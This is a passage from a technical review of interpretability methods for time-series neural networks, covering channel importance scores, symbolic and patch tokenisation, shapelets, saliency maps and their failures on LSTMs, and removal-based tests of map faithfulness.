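Two air quality researchers worked closely with the team over a year. One studied how pollutants spread through the atmosphere, and the other built forecasts with machine learning. They looked at the strength scores and the importance scores for each channel. The importance scores came from the gradient, the rate at which the forecast changes with each input.

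The experts could explain several of the patterns. Early in training, the five most important channels for forecasting PM2.5 were all PM2.5 and PM10 readings. Wind speed entered the top five by the 120th pass through the data. The experts explained that strong wind blows pollution away, while moderate wind from the right direction carries it to Hong Kong, which has few factories of its own, from factories to the north and west. In a badly polluted spell in January 2018, wind speed and particles again ranked highest, which matched the experts' knowledge that winter winds carry pollution from the Pearl River Delta.

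They were less sure about sulphur dioxide, which also became important later in training. They thought the gas might be a sign of industrial activity, which also produces particles. Shen and colleagues added the US Environmental Protection Agency's explanation that sulphur oxides react in the air to form particles. High sulphur dioxide would help predict PM2.5 under either explanation, so the importance scores could not show which one was right.

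The tool also grouped channels by their strength scores, and PM2.5 and PM10 always ended up together. The experts explained that the same sources produce both in Hong Kong's air, but the grouping may reveal little about the network. If two channels are high in nearly the same hours, they will get nearly the same scores for any unit, even in an untrained network. Other groupings changed with training. Sea-level pressure, station pressure and dew point formed almost a single group after five passes and had split into two by the 40th, so the scores do reflect something the network learned.

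Channel names let the experts judge whether a forecast relied on sensible inputs, which matters when deciding whether to trust it. But this did not give the experts names for individual units. Unit 92 is described as "more sensitive to PM2.5", which is much vaguer than "turns on between quotation marks". The evaluation also consisted of three case studies, with no controlled user study, so it does not show how often experts would find a plausible story for a chance pattern.

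One reason it is hard to match hidden units to named variables is that an ordinary LSTM mixes all its input channels at the first step. In *Exploring interpretable LSTM neural networks over multi-variable data*, Guo, Lin and Antulov-Fantulin gave each variable its own part of the hidden state, and reported better predictions as well. A researcher using this network knows that a unit belongs to wind speed before looking at its activity. But "wind speed" covers everything from calm air to a typhoon, and the researcher still has to find out whether the unit stores an average, a recent peak or something else.

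### Letters and bins

Another approach is to give time series a vocabulary. The best-known early method is symbolic aggregate approximation, or SAX, which Lin and colleagues developed so that they could use the many algorithms that exist for text. It first rescales a series to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then cuts the series into equal frames, averages the readings in each frame, and replaces each average with a letter. The cut-offs make every letter about equally likely if the values follow a bell curve. With three letters they are −0.43 and 0.43:

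```
average below −0.43           a
average from −0.43 to 0.43    b
average of 0.43 or more       c
```

In their example, a series of 128 readings becomes eight frames of 16 readings each and then the string "baabccbc".

Lin and colleagues call this string a word. It has a finite alphabet, it can recur exactly, and its letters have clear boundaries, although these fall every 16 readings regardless of how the series changes. It also preserves some information about distance, because the distance between two strings never exceeds that between the original series. This guarantee makes SAX useful for searching large collections.

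The letters carry very little shared meaning. A "c" means a frame's average was in roughly the top third for that series. In the invented windows above, a steady pulse of 95 would become "c" at the desk and "b" during the fever. Averaging can also hide important details, such as a sudden jump from a faulty sensor.

*TimeSliver* (Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of binning in a model that explains its own classifications. It gives each channel its own set of symbols because, according to earlier work it cites, sharing symbols across channels creates semantic ambiguity. "High pulse" and "high temperature" are then different symbols, and each gets most of its meaning from the channel's name. On a synthetic data set, the explanations scored similarly well with two other ways of making symbols, which suggests that the method does not depend on what the symbols stand for.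 The explanations are importance scores for points in time, and an expert still has to say what happened at those points.

Chronos has a far larger vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. One token marks padding and missing values, and another marks the end of a series. The other 4,094 are evenly spaced bins for scaled values from −15 to 15. Neighbouring bins are about 0.0073 apart, or about half a beat per minute for the person at the desk. The tokens are discrete, but a pulse of 95 gets a different one in each window, falling in about bin 2,225 at the desk, bin 2,184 in bed and bin 2,307 for the runner.

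The bins also discard the distances between numbers, which people do understand. We know that 96 is close to 95 and that 140 is much higher. During training, the loss depends only on the probability that Chronos assigns to the correct bin, so it doesn't matter whether the rest goes to neighbouring bins or distant ones. Ansari and colleagues expect the model to learn from the data which bins are close together. Chronos also receives no date or time of day, which might have helped an interpreter tell a night's sleep from a morning run.

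Other vocabularies space their symbols differently or learn them. *Small Vocabularies, Big Gains* (2025) compares even bins with alternatives that include bins that are narrow near zero and wider further out. TOTEM, as described in *Kronos* (2025), learns a codebook, a set of numbered codes that stand for recurring patterns in the data. A code could correspond to a real event, but finding out requires someone to collect examples of, say, code 212 and work out what they have in common, which is the same task as naming a hidden unit. Discrete inputs do not remove that task. *Dissecting Chronos* (Mishra, 2026) called the 4,096 bins a "natural unit of analysis", yet 82.8 percent of the learned features in that study stayed unlabelled.

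### Patches and shapelets

If the meaning of a time series lies in its shape, a useful unit of input has to cover several time steps. PatchTST groups readings into patches of 16 and starts a new patch every 8 steps, so 336 readings become 42 overlapping patches. A patch is long enough to contain a rise, a dip or part of a cycle. But its values are still real numbers, so there is no finite set of patches and exact repeats are rare.

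Nie and colleagues say that patches capture local semantic information, and they show that patches improve forecasts. On road traffic data, adding patches while using the same 336 readings reduced the mean squared error from 0.397 to 0.367. But they did not ask anyone to say what a patch meant, and a patch can help a model forecast without meaning anything to a person.

Fixed patches also have arbitrary boundaries. If the input starts a few steps later, the same heartbeat may fall into two patches instead of one. *Entropy Guided Dynamic Patch Segmentation for Time Series Transformers* (2025) tries to reduce this problem by using a model's uncertainty about the next value to decide where each patch starts. These boundaries follow the data more closely, but they mark where the series is hard for a model to predict, which may not be where a doctor or an engineer would say an event begins.

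The Chronos models have since moved from bins to patches. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) splits each series into non-overlapping patches and uses a neural network to turn them into vectors. It outperforms earlier models on several benchmarks. It differs from the first Chronos in many other ways, so patches may not explain the improvement, but its results show that accurate forecasting does not require a discrete vocabulary. Researchers who want one for interpretation can't count on model developers to keep it.

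Shapelets come closer to restoring meaning. A shapelet is a short piece of a time series that separates two classes especially well. Ye and Keogh introduced the idea in *Time Series Shapelets* (2009), using leaves of the stinging nettle and of *Verbena urticifolia*, a plant people often mistake for nettle. They traced the outline of each leaf and converted it to a series of numbers. They then searched the possible pieces of these series, measuring the distance from each piece to its best match in every leaf and looking for the distance threshold that best divided the two species.

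The best piece came from where the stem joins the leaf. The method classified leaves with a match within a distance of 5.1 as verbena and the rest as nettles. Ye and Keogh could describe the difference in words. A nettle's stem meets the leaf at almost 90 degrees, while a verbena's meets it at a much shallower angle. Insect bites elsewhere on the leaf usually did not affect the result, because the method compares only this small part.

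The search sets a shapelet's boundaries, and a shapelet can recur because a close match is enough. On a graph, the leaf shapelet is just a bend in a line, and its shared meaning came from outside the graph. Ye and Keogh could name it because they could look at the same part of the leaf and because botanists had already sorted the leaves into species.

The same search could describe a unit in a recurrent network. A researcher would label windows according to whether the unit was active and look for the shape that best separates them. One standard data set of 200 series with 275 readings each has 7,480,200 possible shapelets. With so many candidates, some will separate the windows by chance, so the researcher would need to test the best one on new data. If that shape were a steep rise in pulse, its name would still depend on a record of what the person was doing at the time.

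## Why do importance maps go wrong on time-series recurrent networks?

An importance map scores each part of the input for its contribution to the output, so a reader who trusts the map doesn't need to name the network's hidden units. Such maps became popular for images, and early work that applied them to recurrent networks mostly used text. The same calculation runs on sensor data without modification, but the resulting maps often highlight the wrong readings, or highlight the right ones without explaining much.

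### Gradients and integrated gradients

The simplest attribution method uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each input. For an output S and the reading x of channel i at step t, the score is:

```
R(i,t) = | ∂S / ∂x(i,t) |
```

For the rainfall unit, with its memory on day 6 as the output, the gradient is 0.1 for day 6, 0.09 for day 5 and 0.059 for day 1. Day 6 gets the highest score even though it was dry, because an extra millimetre of rain that day would change the memory more than one on any earlier day. The gradient measures the effect of a small change in rainfall, not how much the rain that fell contributed to the memory.

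Gradients also mislead when a unit is close to its limit. The value of tanh(3) is 0.995, but the slope there is only about 0.01. An input that has pushed a unit from 0 almost to its maximum therefore gets a score near zero.

Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, deals with both problems. It starts from a reference value for every input, moves in a straight line to the actual readings, and averages the gradient along the way:

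```
IG(i,t) = (reading − reference value) × average gradient along the line
```

*Time series saliency maps* (Kechris, Dan and Atienza, 2025) describes completeness, the property that makes these scores attractive. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the output for the actual input and the output for the reference values. With no rain as the reference, the method gives the two rainy days the same shares of the rainfall unit's memory as the exact calculation did, and gives the dry days nothing. It also gives the input to the tanh unit its full 0.995. But the result depends on the reference values, and a neutral value is harder to find for a pulse than for rain.

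### One score per word, or one per reading

Importance maps need less detail for text than for time series. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues point out in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) that a map for text classification needs only one score per word. If each word is an embedding of 300 numbers, a 20-word sentence has 6,000 gradients, which the researcher combines into 20 scores. If the method gives credit to the wrong coordinate of the right word, the combined score hardly changes, and readers don't need to know which coordinate mattered.

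In a multichannel time series, the coordinates are the channels, and people do want to know about them. A doctor who receives an alarm needs to know whether the patient's pulse or temperature triggered it, and when. Kratzert and colleagues' river model reads five channels over 365 days, so a full map has 1,825 scores. *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (2021) introduced *Dynamask*, a method designed to highlight as few readings as possible, partly because maps of long series "can quickly become daunting" to analyse.

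### How early inputs vanish

An input at step t can affect the final output only through the hidden states that come after it. In a plain recurrent network, the chain rule turns this path into a product with one factor for each step:

```
∂S/∂x_t = ∂S/∂h_T · ∂h_T/∂h_(T-1) · ... · ∂h_(t+1)/∂h_t · ∂h_t/∂x_t
```

T is the last step. Each middle factor is the weight matrix U scaled by the slope of tanh, which is at most 1. If these factors shrink the gradient even slightly at each step, the gradient for an input many steps back ends up near zero. This is the vanishing gradient problem, which makes plain recurrent networks hard to train. Ismail and colleagues showed that it also distorts explanations, and called the effect vanishing saliency.

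The LSTM reduces the problem without removing it. If feedback through the gates is weak, the main path from an early input runs along the cell state. For one unit and one channel, it contributes:

```
∂h_T/∂x_t ≈ o_T · (1 − tanh²(c_T)) · f_T · f_(T-1) · ... · f_(t+1) · ∂c_t/∂x_t
```

Each step back in time multiplies the gradient by another forget gate. In the rainfall unit, where the gate is always 0.9, an input 50 steps back keeps 0.9^50, or about 0.5 percent, of the weight of the latest one. With a gate of 0.99 it would keep 61 percent, and with 0.999, 95 percent. How much the weight fades depends on the gates the network has learned, and slow patterns across several units can also preserve an early input's influence.

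The derivation by Ismail and colleagues also concludes that the forget gate controls the decay, but it overstates how steep the decay is. They approximate the factor for each step as o_t ⊙ (1 − tanh²(c_t)) ⊙ f_t, which applies the output gate at every step. With an output gate of 0.5, this would shrink a score by a factor of more than 10^15 over 50 steps, even if the forget gate stayed at 1. In an LSTM, the stored value passes from one cell state to the next without going through the output gate, so the output gate applies only once along this path, at the end.

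A small score for an early input can also be correct. The rainfall unit has lost almost everything about the rain of 50 days ago, so a map that gives that day a tiny score is accurate. The score is wrong only if the network still uses the input. To tell these cases apart, researchers need data in which they know where the useful information is.

### Box tests

Ismail and colleagues made such data artificially. Each sample had 100 channels and 100 steps of random noise. In a box covering certain channels and steps, they added 1 to every reading for one class and subtracted 1 for the other, so only the box could reveal the class. They placed the box early (steps 0 to 30), in the middle (30 to 70) or late (70 to 100), trained several networks, and computed a gradient map for each. They then compared each map with its sample using a weighted Jaccard similarity:

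```
overlap = sum of min(|x|, R) / sum of max(|x|, R), over all readings x and their scores R
```

The table gives the percentage of samples that each network classified correctly, followed by the overlap.

| Network | Early box | Middle box | Late box |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 53.4%, 0.000 | 98.6%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.019 |
| LSTM reading in both directions | 50.7%, 0.000 | 53.2%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.013 |
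| LSTM with attention over its hidden states | 100%, 0.048 | 100%, 0.048 | 100%, 0.045 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 100%, 0.103 | 100%, 0.124 | 100%, 0.110 |

With the early box, the LSTM did little better than chance. It had failed to learn, so the blank area at the start of its map is not evidence against the attribution method. With the middle box, the LSTM classified 98.6 percent of the samples correctly, so it must have used the box, yet its map showed importance only in the last few steps.

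Saturation might explain this. Suppose the box pushes a unit almost to its limit and the forget gate holds it there. Slightly changing any one reading in the box would then barely affect the output, so the gradient would be near zero, even though removing the whole box would change the answer. Integrated gradients might do better here, but Ismail and colleagues tested only the plain gradient, which they took to represent the more complex methods.

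The overlap scores can understate how well a map locates the box. The formula compares the map with the readings, including the noise outside the box, so even a map that marked the box perfectly would score below 1. It also does no rescaling, so a map with tiny scores in exactly the right places would get an overlap near zero.

Another of their results suggests that fading is not the only reason for the low overlap scores. They also trained an LSTM that averages its hidden states over all steps before classifying, which gives every input a short path to the output. It classified 99.9 percent of the early-box samples correctly, but its overlap score was only 0.007. The pictures of the maps are therefore better evidence of fading than the scores.

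### Giving the network a direct view of past inputs

To shorten the path, Ismail and colleagues changed the network. In an ordinary LSTM, the gates at step t receive only the current input x_t. With input-cell attention, they receive a weighted mixture of all the inputs so far:

```
X_t = all inputs from step 1 to step t, stacked as rows
A_t = softmax(W2 tanh(W1 X_t^T))       weights over the steps
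M_t = A_t X_t                          what the gates receive
```

The softmax makes each row of weights sum to 1. A_t has several rows, so the network can attend to several parts of the past at once. In the experiments, Ismail and colleagues averaged the resulting rows of M_t into a single vector the size of an ordinary input. The final step has a direct connection to every earlier input, so the gradient can reach an early reading without passing through dozens of forget gates.

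Early, middle and late boxes then all gave similar overlaps, between about 0.10 and 0.12. When the researchers applied the attention only at the last ten steps, importance reached further back than in the ordinary LSTM but still faded eventually. They also turned images of handwritten digits into series of 28 steps, one per row of pixels, with 28 channels each. The LSTM's maps faded towards the top of the image, which hid the part that distinguishes a 7, whereas the modified network's maps still showed it.

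The test on brain scans is more persuasive because it used real recordings. Each channel measured activity in one brain region while a person did a task and then rested, and the network had to identify the task. Networks trained on the rest periods alone performed at chance, so those periods held no useful information. Yet more than 70 percent of the readings ranked in the top tenth by importance for the LSTM came from the rest periods.

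Removing the tenth of readings that the ordinary LSTM's map ranked highest lowered its accuracy by only 2 percent. When the researchers removed the top tenth from the map of the network with input-cell attention, that network's accuracy fell by 9.5 percent. Removing this second set of readings from the ordinary LSTM's input lowered its accuracy by 6 percent, so the ordinary LSTM had been relying on readings that its own map ranked too low.

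Input-cell attention can't explain an LSTM that is already in use, because it requires training a different network. It also loses a practical advantage of recurrence, which is that an ordinary LSTM can discard each input after reading it. The modified LSTM has to keep the whole series and recompute weights over it at every step. For a year of daily data, that comes to 66,795 weights per row of attention. In one test, where the box moved from sample to sample, the modified network classified 77.6 percent of samples correctly, while the LSTM with attention over its hidden states reached 100 percent.

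### Right times, wrong channels

A year later, much of the same team tested whether better attribution methods or other networks would solve the problem. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) generated 70 synthetic data sets by combining ten layouts of the signal with seven kinds of random process. Each sample had 50 channels and 50 steps. They compared ordinary LSTMs, LSTMs with input-cell attention, Transformers and temporal convolutional networks, which slide learned filters along the series and have no recurrent memory. The attribution methods included gradients, integrated gradients and several that remove or shuffle inputs instead of taking derivatives. The main results covered only networks with above 95 percent accuracy, so failure to learn can't explain poor maps.

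Most maps identified the right time steps but not the right channels. When one channel scored high at a time step, almost all the others did too, whatever their values. The quality of the maps depended more on the network than on the attribution method.

Importance methods performed worst on the LSTM. When the researchers masked the readings that a method ranked highest, accuracy did not fall clearly more than when they masked readings in random order. This was also true of methods that do not use gradients, so vanishing gradients are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Some rankings may also have been better than they looked, because a network with many redundant clues can lose important readings and still classify correctly.

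To test whether the layout of the data mattered, Ismail and colleagues gave the same samples to an image network, which treats time and channels as the two dimensions of an image. Its maps identified the right readings across both time and channels. They also fed the handwritten digits to a temporal convolutional network in three layouts. The maps were readable when the digits were a single channel of 784 steps, but harder to read with two channels of 392 steps or 28 channels of 28 steps. Since the pixels were the same in every layout, combining channels with time caused the problem, even in a network without recurrence. Ismail and colleagues did not recommend treating time series as images, because this can make the models perform worse.

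They left the exact mathematical mechanism as an open question. The update equation of a plain recurrent network suggests one contributing factor. The gradient for all the channels at step t is:

```
∂S/∂x_t = W^T δ_t
```

Here δ_t measures how sensitive the output is to each unit's total input at step t. All channels share the same δ_t at a given step, so their scores differ only through the input weights W, which don't change over time. When δ_t is large, every channel with sizeable weights therefore gets a high score, even one that carries only noise at that step and its signal at another. The same thing happens in a language network, but researchers don't see it because they combine the coordinates of each word.

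### Temporal saliency rescaling

Since the maps were better at finding times than channels, the 2020 team proposed scoring the two separately. Their method, temporal saliency rescaling, works on top of any existing attribution method:

1. Compute the ordinary map.
2. Set all channels at one time step to zero, compute the map again, and add up how much all its scores have changed. This total is the time score of that step. Repeat for every step.
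3. At each step whose time score exceeds a threshold, set one channel at a time to zero and add up the changes in the same way. This gives each channel a score. At all other steps, the channel scores are zero.
4. Multiply the time score by the channel score to get the final score for each reading.

Suppose step 20 has a time score of 4, and masking at that step gives a channel score of 2 for pulse and 0.1 for temperature. Multiplying the time score by each channel score gives final scores of 8 for pulse and 0.4 for temperature, even if the two had equal scores in the original map.

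The researchers measured the gain from rescaling on a temporal convolutional network, using the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of the highlighted importance that falls on true signal, and recall reflects how much of the signal the map highlights. With plain gradients, rescaling raised the area from 0.331 to 0.399 when the box was in the middle, and from 0.225 to 0.335 when it moved between samples. The rescaled maps still contained many errors. They also looked better for the other networks, including the LSTM, but not with an attribution method that adds noise to the gradients.

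The method requires considerable computation. Masking every channel at every step of a 50-by-50 series takes 2,550 recalculations of the map, compared with 300 if only a tenth of the steps pass the threshold. Masking each channel over the whole series takes only 100, but gives a channel the same relative importance at every step. The method is still used in work such as *An Explainable Neural Radiomic Sequence Model with Spatiotemporal Continuity* (2025), which combines it with integrated gradients in a model that estimates lung ventilation from CT scans.

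Rescaling does not deal with correlation between readings, which *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) identifies as another source of error. In a simplified version of its example, there are two readings, x1 and x2, and x2 is always half of x1. One model outputs x2, and another outputs x2 + (x2 − 0.5 x1). The bracket is always zero on real data, so both models give the same output. For readings of 8 and 4, that output is 4. With zero as the reference value, integrated gradients gives x1 a score of 0 in the first model and −4 in the second.

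The 2026 paper counts the −4 as a mistake, because the first reading adds nothing once the second is known. Four gradient methods and four methods based on removing inputs all made this mistake. But the second model uses the first reading, and its output would change if a faulty sensor altered only that reading. Whether the score is wrong depends on whether the user wants to understand the model's formula or its behaviour on normal data. The tests used small formulas like these rather than trained recurrent networks, so they show that the error can occur but not how often it does.

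### Signals that no single time point contains

Even a perfect score for every reading can be useless if the information lies in a rhythm. Kechris and colleagues built a small convolutional network by hand, so they knew exactly how it separated waves of about 1 hertz (cycle per second) from waves of about 4 hertz. One filter let slow waves through, another let fast waves through, and the network compared the strengths of the two outputs. This rule depends on the spacing between readings, which no single reading contains. Integrated gradients produced a map with regularly spaced peaks, which gave little hint of the rule.

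*What about the Latent Space?* (Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi, 2023) tested this problem more widely on simulated single-channel series. The class depended on whether a short shape was present in four experiments, and on the frequency, timing or height of the strongest wave in the other six. Integrated gradients and three other common methods failed to produce relevant maps when the class depended on a property of the wave. They failed on convolutional networks as well as LSTMs, as the team had already reported in a workshop paper, *Post-hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance*.

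Here too, the networks caused some of the trouble. *What about the Latent Space?* reports that the ordinary LSTM classified waves by frequency with 97 percent accuracy but reached only 52 percent when the classes differed in the timing of the wave, so it had not learned a timing rule that a map could explain. An LSTM with input-cell attention reached 95 percent on the same timing task, and the researchers found its attention weights consistently reliable as explanations. When a map remains unreadable, they suggest showing the user a similar series from the other class so that the difference is visible.

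Another solution is to express the scores in different units. A Fourier transform rewrites a series as a sum of waves, each with its own frequency and strength, and the inverse transform turns the waves back into the original series. Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, place the inverse transform in front of a trained network:

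```
series → Fourier transform → waves → inverse transform → same series → network
```

The network receives the same numbers as before, so its output does not change and it needs no retraining. But the waves are now an earlier layer, so an attribution method can carry its scores back one more step to them without changing the total score.

One test used a small network that had to detect which of four frequencies were present in a series of 2,560 steps. The importance scores for individual time steps were spread almost evenly across the series. When the scores were assigned to frequencies instead, 94 percent of the positive score fell on the four correct ones, or 80 percent when the series contained strong noise. Plain gradients put only 51 percent on those frequencies, because they ignore how strong each wave is.

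A second case shows that a convincing map can hide a fault. Vielhaben and colleagues examined a convolutional network that sorted heartbeats into five types with 95.3 percent accuracy. For a normal beat, the map over time highlighted the sharp spike that a cardiologist would also look at. The frequency map, however, gave much of the score to frequency zero, the average level of the signal. This average had the highest score in 44.3 percent of the test beats, although cardiologists don't use it to tell beats apart. The map over time could not reveal this, because every reading contributes equally to the average.

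Kechris and colleagues extended integrated gradients to any smooth, reversible transform. They tested it on a convolutional network with attention that estimated heart rate from a wrist sensor. Deleting the top 3 percent of frequencies changed the estimate by an average of 66.39 beats per minute, compared with 10.13 for the top 3 percent of time points. This comparison somewhat favours frequencies, because deleting a frequency affects the whole recording, while deleting a time point affects only that point. The individual maps are more directly useful for examining errors. In one recording where the estimate was off by 26.78 beats per minute, the highlighted frequencies did not come from the heart, which suggests that the network had picked up interference such as arm movement.

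The user has to choose the transform. For electrical recordings of the brain, Kechris and colleagues used one that separates the mixed channels into independent sources. For a forecasting model, they split the series into a trend and a seasonal pattern. They warn that a poor choice can produce clean but misleading maps. The Fourier map was readable because heart rate is a frequency, so a doctor can interpret 1.2 hertz as a pulse rate.

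### Which failures come from recurrence?

Early inputs fade because of the network's architecture, so the same problem can occur with text. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, describes recurrent networks as processing sequences, including language, with a memory that decays through vanishing gradients. An importance map for an LSTM that classifies a 500-word review could therefore give the opening sentence almost no score, even if the network used it. Readers would be more likely to notice this error in a review than in a time series, because they could see that the sentence said "worst meal of my life".

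Attention reduces the problem by connecting each input position directly to the output, as the textbook explains, so moving from LSTMs to Transformers should help with this failure. *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) reports that in selective state-space models, a newer recurrent design, recurrence still makes it difficult to find which parts of a video drive a prediction. Its method unrolls the recurrence from the point where the classifier reads the state, much as expanding the rainfall unit's formula gave the weight of each day, and needs only one run of the network. The method was competitive with others that need much more computation, but it was tested on video rather than sensor readings.

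The confusion between channels has a cause other than recurrent memory, since it also occurs in temporal convolutional networks, which have no such memory. It gets worse as soon as a series has two channels instead of one. Language networks have hundreds of coordinates per word, but this isn't a problem in practice, only because nobody needs a separate score for each coordinate. A method that scores only time points can avoid the problem in the same way. The classifier by Pandey and colleagues does this, and it improved on the best competing method by an average of 18 percent on four synthetic data sets with known answers. A user who also needs to know which sensor mattered would need another method.

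The map for the 1-hertz and 4-hertz waves was uninformative because the highlighted points had no meaning. Neither recurrence nor the number of channels can explain this, since the network was convolutional and read a single channel. *Don’t get me wrong* (2025) reached a similar view after testing nine attribution methods on convolutional networks. It describes time series as less intuitive than images and language, and adds that the methods often contradict one another.

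In *GRAIL*, Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026) object, like De Felice and colleagues, that a single highlighted time step does not express what the evidence means to a doctor. They try to restore that meaning by scoring whole regions of a heartbeat that experts have already named, such as the P-wave, when the upper chambers of the heart activate. Regions matter because two readings with the same voltage can belong to different ones. In one beat, the highest score went to the spike from the lower chambers, the main region cardiologists use to diagnose the condition in question.

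These names came from cardiologists, who had marked the regions in the recordings. For unmarked data, GRAIL can search for boundaries automatically and describe each region by properties such as its level, trend or peak. But an engineer who learns that the peak between steps 40 and 60 mattered still has to work out what the machine was doing then.

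## How can an importance map be checked when people cannot read the input?

In the box tests, researchers planted the signal themselves, so they could compare each map with it. A real recording has no planted signal to check against. Ismail and colleagues write that with time series of many channels "we cannot rely on human perception", as people do when they look at highlighted words in a sentence.

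### Convincing maps and faithful maps

Even for text, reading the highlighted words is a weaker check than it seems. Suppose a network has learned that reviews of one director's films are usually negative, and a review calls the director's latest film the worst of the year. A map that highlights "worst" will satisfy readers, though the network may have relied on the director's name. Researchers call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it reflects what the model used. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still divides the evaluation of explanations this way.

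*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) offered tests of both properties. It collected seven text datasets in which people had marked the passages, called rationales, that support each answer. The tasks include judging film reviews, checking claims against sources and finding the results of clinical trials. On six of the datasets, average agreement between annotators ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, so people mostly marked the same words. Few time series could provide human rationales to compare a map against, although cardiologists can mark the parts of a heartbeat.

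Overlap with the human rationales measures plausibility. To estimate faithfulness, DeYoung and colleagues instead remove text and watch the model's output:

```
comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the highlighted passages)
sufficiency       = p(full text) − p(highlighted passages alone)
```

If a model gives its original answer a probability of 0.90 on the full text, 0.30 without the highlighted passages and 0.85 on those passages alone, comprehensiveness is 0.60 (0.90 − 0.30) and sufficiency is 0.05 (0.90 − 0.85). A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

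*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) argues that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, because people mark the parts of the input they think a model ought to use. A good explanation of a wrong answer may look wrong to them. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020), whose models include an LSTM, adds that explanations resembling human rationales may still score poorly on sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

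If this is right, people's inability to understand time series is a smaller problem for checking importance maps than the remark by Ismail and colleagues suggests. A program can remove readings as easily as words, without anyone having to understand them. The difficulty is deciding what should replace the removed readings.

### What should replace a removed reading?

A language network can still process a text after a word is deleted, because it accepts texts of many lengths. In an hourly series, deleting an hour would join two hours that were never adjacent and shift all the later ones, so researchers usually keep the time step and replace its reading with a reference value.

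Zero is a sensible replacement value for rainfall, but a pulse of zero means cardiac arrest, and zero degrees is an ordinary winter temperature. The average is a possible reading, but an average pulse in the middle of a sprint looks like a sudden collapse. If the data have been rescaled, a zero in the input may already represent the average.

The choice can reverse a ranking. Take a memory unit with a shorter memory than the rainfall unit:

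```
c_t = 0.5 c_(t-1) + 0.5 x_t
```

In this example, x_t is a person's pulse at minute t, and the memory starts at 70, the person's resting pulse. After readings of 70, 110, 82 and 72, the memory holds 79. The table shows how this value changes when we replace one reading at a time with a reference value.

| Minute | Pulse | Change with 0 as reference | Change with 70 as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
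| 1 | 70 | −4.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 110 | −13.8 | −5 |
| 3 | 82 | −20.5 | −3 |
| 4 | 72 | −36.0 | −1 |

With a baseline of zero, minute 4 is the most important and the spike in minute 2 ranks third. With a baseline of 70, the two swap places. Both columns are correct, but the zero baseline compares the readings with a stopped heart, while the baseline of 70 compares them with a person at rest, which is probably the comparison a doctor would want.

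Replacing a reading with a neighbouring one avoids strange values but can preserve the signal or even strengthen it. If the reading at minute 3 is replaced with the 110 from minute 2, a one-minute spike becomes a two-minute spike and the memory rises by 7, a larger change than any in the last column.

A series with replaced values may also look unlike anything in the training data. The output could then change because the input is unusual rather than because evidence was removed. Recurrence can make this worse because the effect of an unusual value carries through later hidden states until it fades.

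In their 2020 benchmark, Ismail and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing replacements from the process they had written to generate the data. They also removed readings up to a given share of the total importance score, rather than a fixed number of readings, because scores fell exponentially down the ranking. Even so, a steep drop in accuracy did not show that a map was right, since in most cases the methods that caused the steepest drops matched the planted signal worst.

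### Replacement methods designed for time series

Researchers working on real recordings have to estimate what a plausible replacement would be. FIT, a method from 2020, withholds the current readings of some channels and draws new ones from a generative model trained on how such series usually continue. Dynamask blends a reading with an average of the readings around it, and learns which readings it can blur without changing the prediction. With a three-minute average, the pulse of 110 in the example would become 87, which is believable but still retains some of the spike.

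Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, describe the latest version of TimeX++, which learns its replacements. One network chooses a mask M, with a 1 for each reading to keep and a 0 for each reading to replace. The method then builds a patchwork:

```
patchwork = M ⊙ x + (1 − M) ⊙ b
```

The values in b come from the distribution of the dataset. Because a patchwork can jump abruptly where kept and replaced readings meet, a second network produces a smoother series from x and M. Training pushes this series to stay close to the patchwork, resemble real data and preserve the classifier's original prediction. It also pushes the mask to be compact and to keep continuous stretches.

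The second network receives the whole original series, including the readings that M is supposed to remove. It could carry some of the evidence from those readings into the new series, which would make the mask look more complete than it is. The penalty for differing from the patchwork limits this but does not rule it out.

On four synthetic datasets with known answers, TimeX++ had the highest area under the precision-recall curve. On one of them it scored 0.891, compared with 0.752 for integrated gradients and only 0.220 for Dynamask, so a design made for time series is no guarantee of a better map. For real data, Zheng and colleagues had to fall back on a removal test with fixed reference values. They replaced the top tenth of readings and measured how well the classifier still performed, where a lower score suggests a better map. These are the results for recordings of brain activity from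 an epilepsy dataset:

| Source of the ranking | Replaced by the mean | Replaced by zero |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.939 | 0.940 |
| Dynamask | 0.816 | 0.361 |
| TimeX | 0.852 | 0.454 |
| TimeX++ | 0.845 | 0.355 |

Changing the reference value affected the scores here far more than changing the method did. Dynamask scored best when the reference value was the mean, and TimeX++ scored best when it was zero. The best method also changed on two of the other four real datasets, but all these differences between leading methods were within the reported error ranges. The scores appear to be areas under the ROC curve, as in the team's other removal tests. If so, guessing would score 0.5, and a score of 0.361 would mean that the zeros pushed the classifier towards wrong answers as well as hiding the evidence for right ones.

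### When two checks disagree

If removal tests measure whether a map is right, they should agree with planted signals wherever researchers can run both. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, tested this on single-channel series of 150 steps. Each series was random noise with a level shift, pulse, sine wave or rising trend added at a random position. In each dataset, both classes had the same kind of pattern, but in class 1 it was either twice as strong or twice as long as in class 0. Four patterns and two kinds of difference gave eight datasets.

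The team trained two convolutional networks on each dataset and made maps with gradients, integrated gradients and a method that removes inputs. They measured each map's overlap with the planted pattern, and compared removal from the top of the ranking with removal from the bottom:

```
degradation score = average of (p after removing the k lowest-ranked readings
                                − p after removing the k highest-ranked readings)
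```

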